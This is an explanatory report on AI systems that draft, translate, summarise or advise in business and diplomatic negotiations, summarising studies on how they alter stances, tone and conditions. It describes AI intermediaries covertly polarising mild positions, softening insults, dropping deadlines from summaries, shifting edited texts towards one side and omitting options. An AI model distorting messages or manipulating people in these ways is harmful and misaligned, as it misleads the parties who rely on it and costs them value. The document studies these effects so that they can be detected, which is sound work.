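# Persuasion and influence through AI intermediaries in diplomacy and business, and how it can be detected

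## What is machine-mediated communication, and when does it become manipulation?

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which a computer system writes, changes, translates or summarises some of the messages. Everyday examples include the replies a phone suggests under a text message and the machine translation of a letter. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, large language models (programs trained on huge collections of text to produce new text) have brought the practice into business correspondence and diplomacy, where people use them to draft offers, condense position papers and prepare for talks.

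An AI intermediary is any AI system that produces, changes, translates or summarises messages passing between people. Much of this work is useful, but the system can also add emphasis or drop a condition without either party noticing. It can be hard to tell whether such a change is manipulation, bias or a mistake.

The term comes from communication research. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines it as communication between people in which "a computational agent operates on behalf of a communicator", changing, extending or generating messages to reach some goal. The definition excludes voice assistants such as Siri, which represent no other person, and the algorithms that rank a news feed, which affect communication only indirectly. The paper describes systems along five dimensions: how much the system changes, in which medium it works, what it optimises the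 message for, how much it does without supervision, and whether it serves the sender or the receiver. In an exchange of written offers, the medium hardly matters, but the other four dimensions do. The optimisation goal matters most, because a message that a system has tuned to sound agreeable may be a worse bargaining message than the one its author wrote.

The definition is a little narrow for negotiations. *IMAGINE* (2022) objects that it covers how messages are made but neglects how people receive them. This is partly unfair, because Hancock and colleagues did foresee tools that work for the receiver, though they said much less about them. The definition also leaves out advice. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people who use AI to decide what to raise with someone and how to approach them. They call this AI-guided communication, to distinguish it from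 having a system write the message. If a negotiator asks a chatbot which concession to offer first and then writes the letter herself, none of the letter is machine-written. The chatbot may still have shaped the deal more than a spelling corrector could, so the subject should include advice.

### The places an intermediary can occupy

The seven roles in the table differ in whom the system serves and, more importantly for detection, in who can compare the original with the system's output.

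| Role | Whom it serves | Who sees the original |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting words | The writer | The writer, who accepts or ignores each suggestion; the recipient sees only what arrives |
| Rewriting a draft | The writer | The writer, who can hold the two versions side by side; the recipient never sees the draft |
| Translating | Both parties, or whichever one ordered the translation | Often both have it, but usually neither can read both versions |
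| Summarising | The reader | The reader can open it, but wanted the summary so as not to; the author rarely sees the summary |
| Advising one side | That side only | There may be no message yet; the counterpart sees neither the question nor the advice |
| Mediating between both | Both parties, supposedly alike | Each party sees its own message; sometimes only the mediator sees everything |
| Negotiating as a delegate | The party that deployed it | The system writes the messages; its owner may read the log afterwards |

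When a system suggests or rewrites a message, the sender can check it simply by comparing the two versions, but people do not necessarily do so. The suggested replies that Hancock and colleagues discussed leaned towards cheerful phrases such as "sounds great!", and *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) cites an experiment in which such replies changed how participants wrote and raised their trust in the other person. Those were ordinary two-person conversations. A procurement manager reading a supplier's warm email has more reason to be suspicious, so the effect may differ in size. But in both settings the recipient credits the warmth to the sender, because senders commonly do not disclose that a system was involved.

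Machine translations are hard to check because, unless someone involved is bilingual, the sender can read only the original and the recipient only the output. Summaries are easier to check, since the full text is usually one click away, but the people who most need a summary have the least time to read the original. *Diplomacy in the AI Era* (Foloppe, 2025) describes missions to the United Nations in Geneva with five or fewer diplomats. They receive more documents than they can process, and draft resolutions are often available only in a language they did not study in. AI could help them a good deal, as Foloppe argues, but it would also leave them dependent on output they are badly equipped to check.

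An AI adviser is an intermediary that privately helps one party. Humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with armed groups and local authorities for access to civilians, already use general chatbots this way. In *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) found that some negotiators used ChatGPT to summarise cases, and others turned to it for alternative options.

An AI mediator communicates with all parties and is supposed to be neutral between them. The 2020 definition fits this case poorly, because it assumes one communicator on whose behalf the system acts, and a mediator has at least two. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tests a related arrangement inside groups, in which the system paraphrases a dissenting member's message and posts the paraphrase as its own. This is meant to protect a junior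 person who disagrees with a senior one. The protection depends on the rest of the group never seeing the original, so they cannot tell whether the paraphrase is faithful.

In the most automated cases, a system negotiates by itself. Ma and colleagues describe how Walmart used software from the company Pactum to bargain with suppliers over narrow contract terms and reached agreements with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. The other party in such a negotiation at least has a chance to know that a machine is involved, unlike the recipient of an email that AI has rewritten.

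### How common this already is

The measurements of AI writing closest to negotiation cover press releases, which, like diplomatic notes, state an institution's position in careful language. *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, an announcement from the journal publisher Cell Press carried by Scimex, describes a study that ran a detection program over consumer complaints, job postings, and press releases from companies and the United Nations. The estimated AI share across these texts rose from 1.5% to 15% in the nine months after ChatGPT's release, and in 2024 it was nearly a quarter for corporate press releases. The detector has trouble identifying AI text that a person has heavily edited, so the true shares are probably higher.

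Those figures are now two years old. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of public web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages collected since 2019 and is corrected for detector errors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. It is markedly lower on .gov sites than on .com sites.

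Pew Research Center ran 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 through one of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used, and found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10%. Some of the gap presumably comes from what each team counted, since Pew reports pages that the detector flagged, while the larger figure is a corrected estimate that includes pages AI has merely edited. Still, the results of two careful teams in adjacent months differ more than twofold, which suggests that estimates across the field are too imprecise to rely heavily on any one of them.

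AI-generated text is also increasing in government documents, though at lower levels. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran a detector on 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. It flagged almost nothing in 2021. By early 2026 it flagged on average 5% of the text in the American documents and 7% in the Chinese ones, with wide uncertainty (1 to 11% and 2 to 12%), and only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant rise. China's internet regulator had the highest score, at 13%, while releases from the White House science office showed no signal. The company behind the detector helped fund the study, and the method cannot distinguish documents drafted by a model from those it only edited. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*,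 used their own classifier and found a steady increase in undisclosed use in the British and Swedish parliaments from 2022 onwards.

All of this is published text. Outsiders cannot run a detector on the notes that two delegations exchange, so the evidence about negotiation itself consists of what practitioners say they do.

In May 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told an audience of software engineers about an assistant he had assembled from open-source parts and used through WhatsApp. The Star's *Can AI broker peace?* (2026) calls it a diplomatic "second brain". According to his ministry's transcript, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026), he uses language models to draft briefs, speeches and answers to parliamentary questions, and keeps a searchable memory of speeches and transcripts. He was visiting twelve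 countries that month and said he had not dared to switch the assistant off. He also said that a person in authority can delegate work but not accountability. The assistant he described advises him and helps with drafting, and he did not claim that it negotiates.

Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for investment and economic cooperation, told a Moscow conference in November 2026 that one can ask a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like. According to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*, he said one can then ask, "How can this agreement better reflect Russia's stance". Russia, Ukraine and the United States resumed three-way talks the same month. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* reports that Dmitriev insisted on verifying the results every time and did not say whether he had used AI to prepare for negotiations himself. His remarks are evidence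 that a senior envoy recommends the practice, but not that any clause under negotiation came from a model.

The request he described is not improper, because a party's own draft is supposed to favour that party. The same slant would be a problem in a text that its reader believed was neutral, or in a party's draft if it favoured the other side.

### What can move in a negotiation

A small sale can illustrate what such a tilt could be worth. A baker wants to sell a used oven, and a café owner wants to buy it. A dealer has offered the baker €6,000, so she will not accept less. The café owner can get an equally good oven elsewhere for €9,000, so he will not pay more. These figures are their reservation points, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away, and neither knows the other's.

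Any price between 6,000 and 9,000 euros leaves both better off than no deal. At a price of P, the baker gains P − 6,000 and the café owner gains 9,000 − P. These gains always add up to 3,000, so each extra euro for one is a euro less for the other. Negotiation researchers call this dividing a fixed value.

An anchor is an opening offer that pulls later offers towards it, and so can influence the final price. If the baker opens at €8,800 instead of €6,500, the café owner will tend to make higher counter-offers, even if he thinks her figure is absurd.

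Now suppose the café owner has to hire a van for €400 to collect the oven, while the baker could deliver it for €100. With delivery, the oven is worth €9,400 to him and her lowest acceptable price rises to €6,100, so the gap between the two figures grows from €3,000 to €3,300. Each of them gains €1,650 at a price of €7,750 with delivery, compared with €1,500 at €7,500 without it. The extra €300 is joint value, and it exists only because they found a term that costs one of them less than it is worth to the other.

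An intermediary can affect every part of this negotiation. A drafting assistant that changes "€8,800" to "around €8,400" to make the offer sound reasonable gives away part of the anchor. A translation that turns "I would struggle to go above €8,000" into "I can go up to €8,000" reveals something close to the speaker's reservation point. A summary that leaves out the offer to deliver destroys €300 of value. This last kind of loss is the hardest to notice because nobody profits from it, and both parties may still sign at €7,500 and be satisfied.

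Real negotiations are messier than the oven example. A trade agreement has hundreds of terms, many without a price, and a government's reservation point shifts with domestic politics. The parties are often bargaining over the exact wording, which is why, as Foloppe notes, the closing phase of multilateral talks can take so long. The example shows what kinds of value can move, but not how much moves in practice.

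### Persuasion, framing, bias and deception

People use the word manipulation for almost any influence they dislike, so it helps to peel off its neighbours.

Persuasion changes someone's mind while that person generally knows that somebody is trying to. If the baker writes that her oven has two years of guarantee left, she is persuading, and the café owner can ask to see the papers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes persuasion by awareness and consent. People are persuaded when they know about the influence and meaningfully assent to it. Without that assent, influence they know about is coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable choice. Some cases are hard to classify. The paper mentions graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which convey no new facts and make no argument, yet few people would call them manipulation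 without hesitating.

Framing means presenting the same facts so that some considerations weigh more than others. A price of €7,800 is €1,200 less than the café owner would pay elsewhere, and it is also €1,800 more than the dealer offers. Both statements are true, but they invite different reactions. Every message has to put something first, so framing is unavoidable, and an accusation of framing matters only when someone can say which side the framing favors and who chose it.

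An intermediary is biased if its output systematically favours a party, position or outcome, whether or not anyone intended it. Bias is a property of many outputs taken together, so one kind sentence about the buyer does not establish it. An intermediary that wrote a thousand summaries and kept the buyer's conditions more often than the seller's would be biased.

Deception requires a mind, or something that functions like one. Carroll and colleagues report that deception is usually defined as intending to make someone believe what the deceiver believes is false, which can be done with true statements. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because a person can also manipulate others without creating false beliefs, for instance by exploiting their fears.

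The most influential view is that manipulation is hidden influence, and recent work on AI still follows it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user cannot see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. That warning seems right, because much harmless influence goes unnoticed, such as a clearer order of paragraphs, and some manipulation happens in full view, such as an invented deadline that leaves no time to think. A slightly wider definition that handles both cases is influence that works by escaping a person's notice or judgement rather than by giving reasons that the person can assess.

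### Four criteria

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI vary, and they openly discuss the problems with each. They do not offer a finished definition.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when that behaviour would raise its reward in training. Developers commonly tune language models on human ratings, which rewards whatever raters approve of. A summariser, for example, could score well for smooth, confident prose if the raters never opened the source document. An incentive does not prove manipulation, because the system may not act on it. Manipulation can also arise without an incentive, since a model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating the novels and sales copy in its training data.

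A machine has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the product of reasoning or planning about some objective, whether or not it is conscious. How to establish this is still disputed. One idea that Carroll and colleagues discuss is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. With an intermediary, a tester could swap which party stands to gain from an omission and see whether the intermediary's omissions change to match. A definition of manipulation that left out intent would be too broad, because it would include accidents.

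They define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It is hard to decide which kinds of unawareness count. A negotiator may not know that a system was involved at all, or may know that but have no idea what its developers trained it to do. Asking her directly is a poor test because the question suggests the answer.

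An action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Judging harm therefore requires deciding what would have happened otherwise. If this system had not summarised the email, the café owner might have read the whole email, a colleague's summary, or nothing, because he was busy. Whether the system harmed him can depend on which alternative is used for comparison, and that choice is partly a value judgement.

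Carroll and colleagues concentrate on systems that manipulate without any person wanting them to. In negotiations, an intermediary may also be following orders from its operator or one of the parties. The intent is then the human's, and whether the software plans anything matters much less.

### Four cases

**An insult softened in translation.** Suppose the baker and the café owner share no language and write to each other through a machine translator. He writes that her price is an insult and that she must take him for a fool, but she reads only that the price seems rather high to him. The change is about as covert as it could be, because he cannot read the output and she cannot read the original. An incentive is plausible, since people tend to rate courteous text well. Intent is doubtful if the system softens every rude sentence the same way, whoever wrote it.

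It is hard to tell whether the softening did harm. It may have saved the sale, or it may have hidden the fact that he was about to walk away, so that she holds out at €8,800 and loses him. His anger may also have been a bluff, in which case the translation took away his best tactic. On a strict reading, this is an unfaithful translation rather than manipulation. If both parties had switched on an option marked "soften the tone", most of the objection would disappear, because they would have consented to it. Human interpreters face the same choice and disagree about whether to soften what a speaker says.

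**A condition dropped from a summary.** The baker offers to sell the oven for €8,000, including delivery, if the café owner pays by Friday. His email program summarizes this as "Offers €8,000, delivery included." He accepts and pays two weeks later, but by then she has sold the oven to the dealer. Each believes the other broke their agreement.

The harm here is clear, but nobody had to plan it. A summariser that has to be brief will leave something out, and this time it left out the Friday deadline. One such summary is evidence only of an error. Evidence of anything worse has to come from a systematic pattern across many summaries. If most of the missing conditions are the seller's, the intermediary is biased, and if they go missing only when the buyer's firm is paying for the software, somebody should ask whether this is intentional. How often language models omit or alter conditions has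 to be measured.

**The assistant adds an argument to a draft.** The café owner asks an assistant to polish a short message offering €7,000. The polished version adds that similar ovens have been selling for about that price. He reads it, likes it and sends it.

For the baker, this is ordinary persuasion, because she has been given a reason and can look up what ovens sell for. The influence on the café owner is at most weakly covert, since he saw the sentence and could have deleted it. If the claim is untrue, the baker may end up with a false belief, but it is hard to identify a deceiver. The café owner did not know the claim was false, and the account of deception was not designed to settle whether the assistant "believed" anything. The baker will hold him responsible unless she learns about the assistant. Hancock and colleagues cite an early study in which people whose task-oriented conversations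 had gone badly held their partner less responsible when suggested replies were in use.

The argument may also affect the sender, though this is less visible. After reading and approving it, he may come to believe it, and may now think that €7,000 is the fair price when an hour ago it was only an opening bid. If so, the person covertly influenced is the one the assistant was serving.

**A true but one-sided list of options.** The baker asks an AI adviser how she can respond to the €7,000 offer. It gives three options: accept, hold out for €8,800 and risk losing the buyer, or sell to the dealer for €6,000. Every line is accurate, but the list omits offering delivery in exchange for a better price. If the buyer would have agreed to €7,750 with delivery, accepting €7,000 costs her €650.

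The four criteria are hardest to apply to this case. She knows that she is taking advice but not what the advice leaves out, so the influence is partly open and partly hidden. The incentive depends on who runs the adviser. An online marketplace that earns a fee on each completed sale would gain from steering her to accept quickly, while a tool that she pays for herself would not. Measuring harm is difficult because it requires deciding what list she should have received, and every list leaves something out. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about search engines, which can hold coercive power over people who rely on them by hiding some of the choices.

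The case matters in practice because experienced negotiators ask for lists of options. The frontline negotiators in the study by Ma and colleagues found tools that set out options and their risks more useful than tools that recommend a strategy. They accepted occasional errors and biases because they check information with colleagues anyway, though how well this works depends on the negotiator's own expertise. Checking with colleagues is good protection against false statements, but it reveals a missing option only if a colleague happens to think of it.

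### Misleading without a false statement

Carroll and colleagues give an example of how true statements can mislead. If I do not want someone to board a plane, I can tell them about recent plane crashes. The crashes happened, but the listener wrongly concludes that flying has become unusually dangerous, because they assume I would not have mentioned the crashes otherwise.

Readers of an intermediary's output regularly make the same kind of assumption, and they are usually right to. They assume that a summary contains whatever would change their decision, that a list of options includes the serious ones, and that a translation keeps the original author's tone. These assumptions let an intermediary create a false belief through selection, order and emphasis alone. In the example of the dropped Friday deadline, "Offers €8,000, delivery included" accurately described part of the offer, but the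 café owner took it for the whole.

Negotiation makes the problem worse, because negotiators read wording as evidence of the other side's reservation point, the worst deal it would accept. "I would like €8,000" and "I need €8,000" contain the same number, but a buyer will push harder against the first. An intermediary that changes one into the other may move the final price by several hundred euros without misstating any fact about the goods, prices or dates.

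Checking each sentence of a message for truth will therefore not catch this sort of influence. For a translation, rewrite or summary, someone has to compare the output with the original and ask whether a reader of each would reach the same conclusion. Advice is harder to check because it has no original, so it can only be compared with what another competent adviser would have said.

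## How faithfully do language models pass on what a party means?

Negotiators can rarely compare every message with its original, but researchers can compare many thousands. Several groups did so in 2025 and 2026, mostly with political opinions, essays and company reports rather than letters between negotiators. Their results are therefore better evidence of which parts of a message tend to change than of how often they change in a real negotiation.

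### Writing a stance down and reading it back

A stance is a person's position on a proposition, including how strongly they hold it. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stance survives when a language model writes it up and a second model call reads the result.

The first call receives a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. It writes an argument of at most 100 words that fits the stance without naming it. The second call, to the same model, receives only the proposition and the argument, and picks one of the five stances. The stance is preserved if this matches the one given to the first call, and any other answer is stance drift.

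Liu and colleagues ran this 100 times for each stance on each of 112 debate topics. They arranged the results in a transition matrix, a table with a row for each intended stance and a column for each recovered one. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that stance *i* is recovered as stance *j*, so each row sums to 1. A perfectly faithful process would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

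The table below condenses the matrix for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, averaged over all topics. For a neutral message, "stronger" means it arrived as support or opposition.

| Intended stance | Arrives unchanged | Arrives stronger | Arrives weaker | Arrives on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | .996 | – | .002 | .002 |
| Agree | .147 | .777 | .000 | .076 |
| Neutral | .703 | .297 | – | – |
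| Disagree | .136 | .863 | .000 | .001 |
| Disagree strongly | .982 | – | .008 | .011 |

The stance preservation rate is the average of the five diagonal entries, which are the figures in the "unchanged" column. For GPT-5.4 it is

(.996 + .147 + .703 + .136 + .982) / 5 = 2.964 / 5 = .593.

Picking stances at random would give .2. Strong positions nearly always arrive intact, but mild ones do so only about one time in seven. GPT-5.4 seldom puts a message on the wrong side, and it correctly conveys whether a message expresses support, neutrality or opposition about 92% of the time.

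Liu and colleagues sort the errors into five patterns. Polarisation turns a mild stance into a strong one on the same side, and moderation does the reverse. Flipping changes a stance to the opposite side. The other two patterns add a stance to a neutral message or remove the stance from a message that has one. The next table gives the overall rates for the nine models, with polarisation and flipping as shares of all messages.

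| Model | Preservation rate | "Agree" preserved | "Disagree" preserved | Polarisation | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .686 | .599 | .168 | .244 | .005 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .683 | .505 | .161 | .191 | .069 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | .673 | .674 | .642 | .122 | .078 |
| GPT-5.4 | .593 | .147 | .136 | .328 | .018 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .570 | .108 | .310 | .246 | .097 |
| Qwen3-A3B | .545 | .268 | .441 | .216 | .052 |
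| gemma-3n-E4B | .519 | .348 | .114 | .165 | .178 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .514 | .768 | .104 | .174 | .103 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | .438 | .484 | .244 | .158 | .180 |

No model reached .7. Larger models tended to do better, but GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-4.1, so newer models are not necessarily more faithful. Polarisation was more common than moderation in all nine models. If the models simply had trouble telling mild from strong, the two errors should have been about equally common.

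The obvious repairs helped little. GPT-4o-mini stayed between .569 and .586 when Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, supplied worked examples or told the model to check its own output. Making the second call name the stance before choosing a letter gave .559. (The paper's text has .589 here, but its own five success rates average .559.)

GPT-5.4 improved more. An instruction to review the work as an impartial third party raised its success rate from .593 to .637, and adding a medium amount of reasoning, in which the model works through intermediate steps before answering, raised it to .775. The third-party instruction also increased the share of "agree" messages that came across as opposition from 8% to 25%, but adding reasoning cut this to 1%. However, reasoning lowered the success rate for neutral messages from .721 to .607. A negotiator who uses a commercial email assistant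 often has no way to know which of these settings is on.

### Is the fault in the writing or the reading?

A low rate could mean that the first call writes overly strong arguments or that the second reads too much into them. To find out which, Liu and colleagues gave nine people 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned" and compared the majority's reading with the model's.

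Whether the error came from writing or reading the arguments depended on the sender's stance. When the sender mildly disagreed, the human majority recovered "disagree" from all 20 arguments, while GPT-5.4 read all 20 as "disagree strongly", so the error was entirely in the reading. When the sender mildly agreed that AI should be abandoned, all 20 arguments written for that stance opposed abandoning it, and the human readers noticed. One begins by stating that AI should not be abandoned but needs a careful approach.

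Individual annotators matched the human majority 74% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched it 47% of the time. The arguments therefore contained information about strength that the model missed. But the test used only nine readers and one proposition, which was an unusual one for a language model to argue about, so it does not establish that human readers would undo most of the drift on other topics.

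The main experiment also differs from real negotiation. Its topics are debate motions, described in the prompts as concerning the United States. The sender supplies a label, whereas a real negotiator would supply reasons, figures or a draft. The second call has to choose from five options, so it can't record a conditional position such as "agrees, if the price is right". Nobody reviews the argument before it is sent or asks a question when it arrives.

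### When "agree" arrives as "agree strongly"

Drift in strength matters in a negotiation because the parties can find useful trades only if each learns how much the other cares about a point. In the oven sale, the baker asks for payment by Friday, which the café owner can manage, though it will be awkward. He tells his assistant to agree. If the message she receives sounds enthusiastic about the deadline, she will assume it is no trouble for him and offer nothing in exchange. She also proposes to deliver on Sunday, which he would rather avoid but would accept for €50 off. If his mild objection reaches her as a firm refusal, she will drop the idea, and they will lose a trade that might have suited them both.

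When a model exaggerates mild agreement, the recipient can no longer rely on strong language even when the sender means it. Suppose a sender is equally likely to agree mildly or strongly, and GPT-5.4 handles both ends of the exchange. If the output is "agree strongly", the chance that the sender only meant "agree" is .777 / (.777 + .996), or about 44%.

The same thing can happen between governments. A delegation that reports strong foreign support for a clause may build the rest of its proposal on that clause. When the other government later raises a reservation it had all along, it appears to be withdrawing its support.

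Negotiators probably hold mild positions more often than they would if all five stances were equally common. If only the three middle stances occurred, equally often, GPT-5.4's preservation rate would be .329 instead of .593. But negotiators normally write more than a label and can correct a draft. The rates will therefore differ in practice, and nobody has measured by how much. There is stronger evidence for the direction of the error, which is the same in nine models from several developers.

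### Edits that lean towards one side

Directional bias is the average shift towards one side of an issue that a model introduces when it edits texts. An intermediary that strengthens "agree" as often as "disagree" is unfaithful, but it favours nobody because the average position does not change. Measuring directional bias requires comparing each edited text with its original.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested nine models on 13 contested topics, from nuclear energy to school uniforms. The models turned a single-sentence argument into a social media post in one task and improved a post a person had written in the other. They had system instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. The requests were ordinary, such as making a post more polished or more engaging.

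For each topic, five classifiers were built to score the texts. Each classifier checks whether a text is closer to the average of human texts in favour or to the average of those against, and the combined score runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If an original post scores *x* and its edited version scores *y*, the shift is *y* − *x*. The directional bias is the average of these shifts, with a statistical adjustment for the repeated use of the same posts and prompts.

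In one pair, the writer of the original post says sourly that wanting a better world for everyone apparently makes them ugly, and adds a feminist hashtag. The edited version proudly celebrates advocacy for equality and calls the writer beautiful. The original scores .704 and the edited version .965, a shift of .261. Both versions take the same side, but the edit removes the sarcasm, and a reader would picture a different person.

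All nine models showed such biases, though not on every topic. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts, for example, it shifted them towards "in favour" on feminism, abortion and climate change, and against atheism. It also shifted posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which is hard to explain as a political preference and looks more like a general tendency towards positive wording. That tendency cannot explain every shift, however, because the models tended to move texts on the death penalty towards opposing it.

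Tsirtsis and colleagues found a moderate correlation (.41) between the opinion a model expresses when asked directly and the bias it introduces, so the opinion accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the bias. On atheism, the models' direct answers were favourable, but they still edited posts against it. A company that wants a neutral drafting tool would therefore learn rather little from asking a model for its opinions.

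The main analysis leaves out posts that changed sides, reasonably assuming that most users would not publish them, but such changes were sometimes common. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that the classifiers scored as in favour, and fewer than 1% of the posts in favour into posts scored as against. For GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's model in the test, the figures were 19% and 1%.

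These percentages are uncertain because the classifiers make mistakes. They scored 82% of the human posts on feminism correctly, and the sample contained only originals that they had scored correctly, so any mistake on an edited version counted as a change of side. They may also mistake a politer tone for a friendlier position, because supporters and opponents of a cause often write in different tones. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the scores moved in the expected directions when they gave a model an ideological viewpoint. This shows that the scores respond to changes in opinion, but they could still be affected by tone.

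The result is most relevant to diplomacy when talks touch on issues that people also argue about in public, such as climate or human rights. A model that nudges every draft towards climate action would help one group of delegations at a climate conference, even if every delegation used the same model. The result is not evidence that models lean towards buyers or sellers. Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled how small shifts add up across a social network, but two parties exchanging offers are a different case.

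### Asking only for grammar

A cautious negotiator might write a letter herself and ask a model only to correct the grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of editing on 86 essays about self-driving cars, which students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. Three commercial models then received the same drafts and comments, with instructions ranging from general revision to correcting only the grammar.

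The models changed the meaning more than the students did, even when they were told to correct only the grammar. The students' revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models all moved the essays in much the same direction, towards a kind of text that none of the students had written.

A grammar correction can change a writer's meaning. In one example, a student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which contradicts the conclusion. It also added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it is not typical of every edit. In a contract, each of these three changes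 could cause a dispute.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial that seems to contradict the polarisation in *Stance Drift*. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model as they liked. Essays that remained neutral were nearly 70% more common when people used the model heavily. Participants chose how much to use it, so those with weak opinions may have left more of the writing to the model.

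Both results could still be right. Liu and colleagues told the model which side to take, and it argued that side too strongly. A user who gives the model only a topic may get a balanced essay and accept it unchanged. If this explanation holds, the error in a negotiation will depend on the instruction. "Tell them we accept" could produce an enthusiastic letter, while "write something about their proposal" could produce a noncommittal one.

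### What the reader concludes about the writer

Negotiators also read letters for signs of confidence, competence and anger. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measures how AI changes these impressions.

In the main study, 1,501 British adults each expressed their position on three political propositions, giving a rating from 0 to 100, a list of reasons and a paragraph for each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs. The participants edited it until they felt it reflected their opinion and chose which version they preferred. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes without knowing how they were written.

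This design is closer to ordinary use than the stance-drift experiment, because the sender approves the text. But approval was a weak check. Writers changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. The main comparison excludes the 16% of cases in which they preferred their own paragraph.

Readers judged the AI-assisted writers to be more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (7.8) and more optimistic (9.6). They found the writers' paragraphs clearer (9.5) and more informative (23.4). The writers also seemed friendlier and less angry, and the odds that a reader placed them in a higher category of education were about five times as high. The three models shifted impressions in the same direction on nearly every attribute.

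The size of the change depended on what the writer had supplied. Across the attributes measured on a 0–100 scale, the change averaged 10.5 points when the model was given only a number, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it only rewrote one. Writing the first draft without the model therefore seems to remove about half of the distortion.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found the impressions less accurate with AI than without it. This favours their use of the word "distortion", although about half of those who preferred the AI's version said one reason was that it expressed what they meant better than they could themselves.

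The writers disliked some of these changes in principle, especially seeming more extreme, but they seldom acted on it. In a second study, pop-up warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. In a third, explicitly instructing the model to preserve the writer's position reduced the added extremity only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could have been chance. The added extremity fell by more than half, to 3.4 points, when the model wrote several candidates and a separate, specially trained model selected the one it predicted would least distort the writer's position. This also made the text less popular, because it lost some of the clarity and confidence the writers liked. A vendor selling such a tool to negotiators would have to explain why its letters sound less impressive than a competitor's.

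Two further studies tested whether these impressions affected readers' trust and opinions. Readers could send part of a real 20 pence to a paragraph's author, who would receive triple the amount and could return some of it. They sent 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI. AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' own opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. Where the AI had changed impressions only slightly, the gain in trust was small and the persuasive advantage disappeared.

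Sounding confident partly benefits a negotiator, because an offer that seems firm suggests that its author can walk away. But the benefit shrinks if the other side uses the same tool, and the tool also narrows differences in how confident people seem. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. This makes it harder for their counterparts to tell which writers are close to their reservation points. The loss of anger may also matter, because anger can be an early warning that talks are about to fail.

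Röttger and colleagues point out that people with more at stake may edit more carefully, and that readers who deal with someone repeatedly have other evidence to rely on. Both points apply to diplomats who have known each other for years, but less to a purchasing department that answers fifty suppliers in a morning.

### Summaries that lose the conditions

A summary should include anything that would change the reader's decision. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether summaries do this, using 300 management discussions from large American companies' quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of such companies' calls with investors.

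Their method is structured like the stance-drift experiment. A decision model reads the full document and judges whether it is good, neutral or bad news for an investor, then reads a summary and judges again. If the most likely verdict changes, the summary has flipped the decision. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so Lee and colleagues also had the decision models read the full document a second time, without a summary.

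Rereading the full quarterly reports reversed 7.0% of the decisions on them, while reading summaries by GPT-5.4 mini, about 4% as long, reversed 31.5%. For the investor calls, the figures were 5.7% and 24.9%.

Missing qualifications explain part of this. Lee and colleagues split the reports into single facts and labelled some as headlines and others as context, meaning the caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts a reader needs to interpret the headlines. Context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. When they added the missing context back to summaries that had changed a decision, the decision reverted to the original in 37% of cases, compared with 16 to 19% when they added the same number of random or routine facts.

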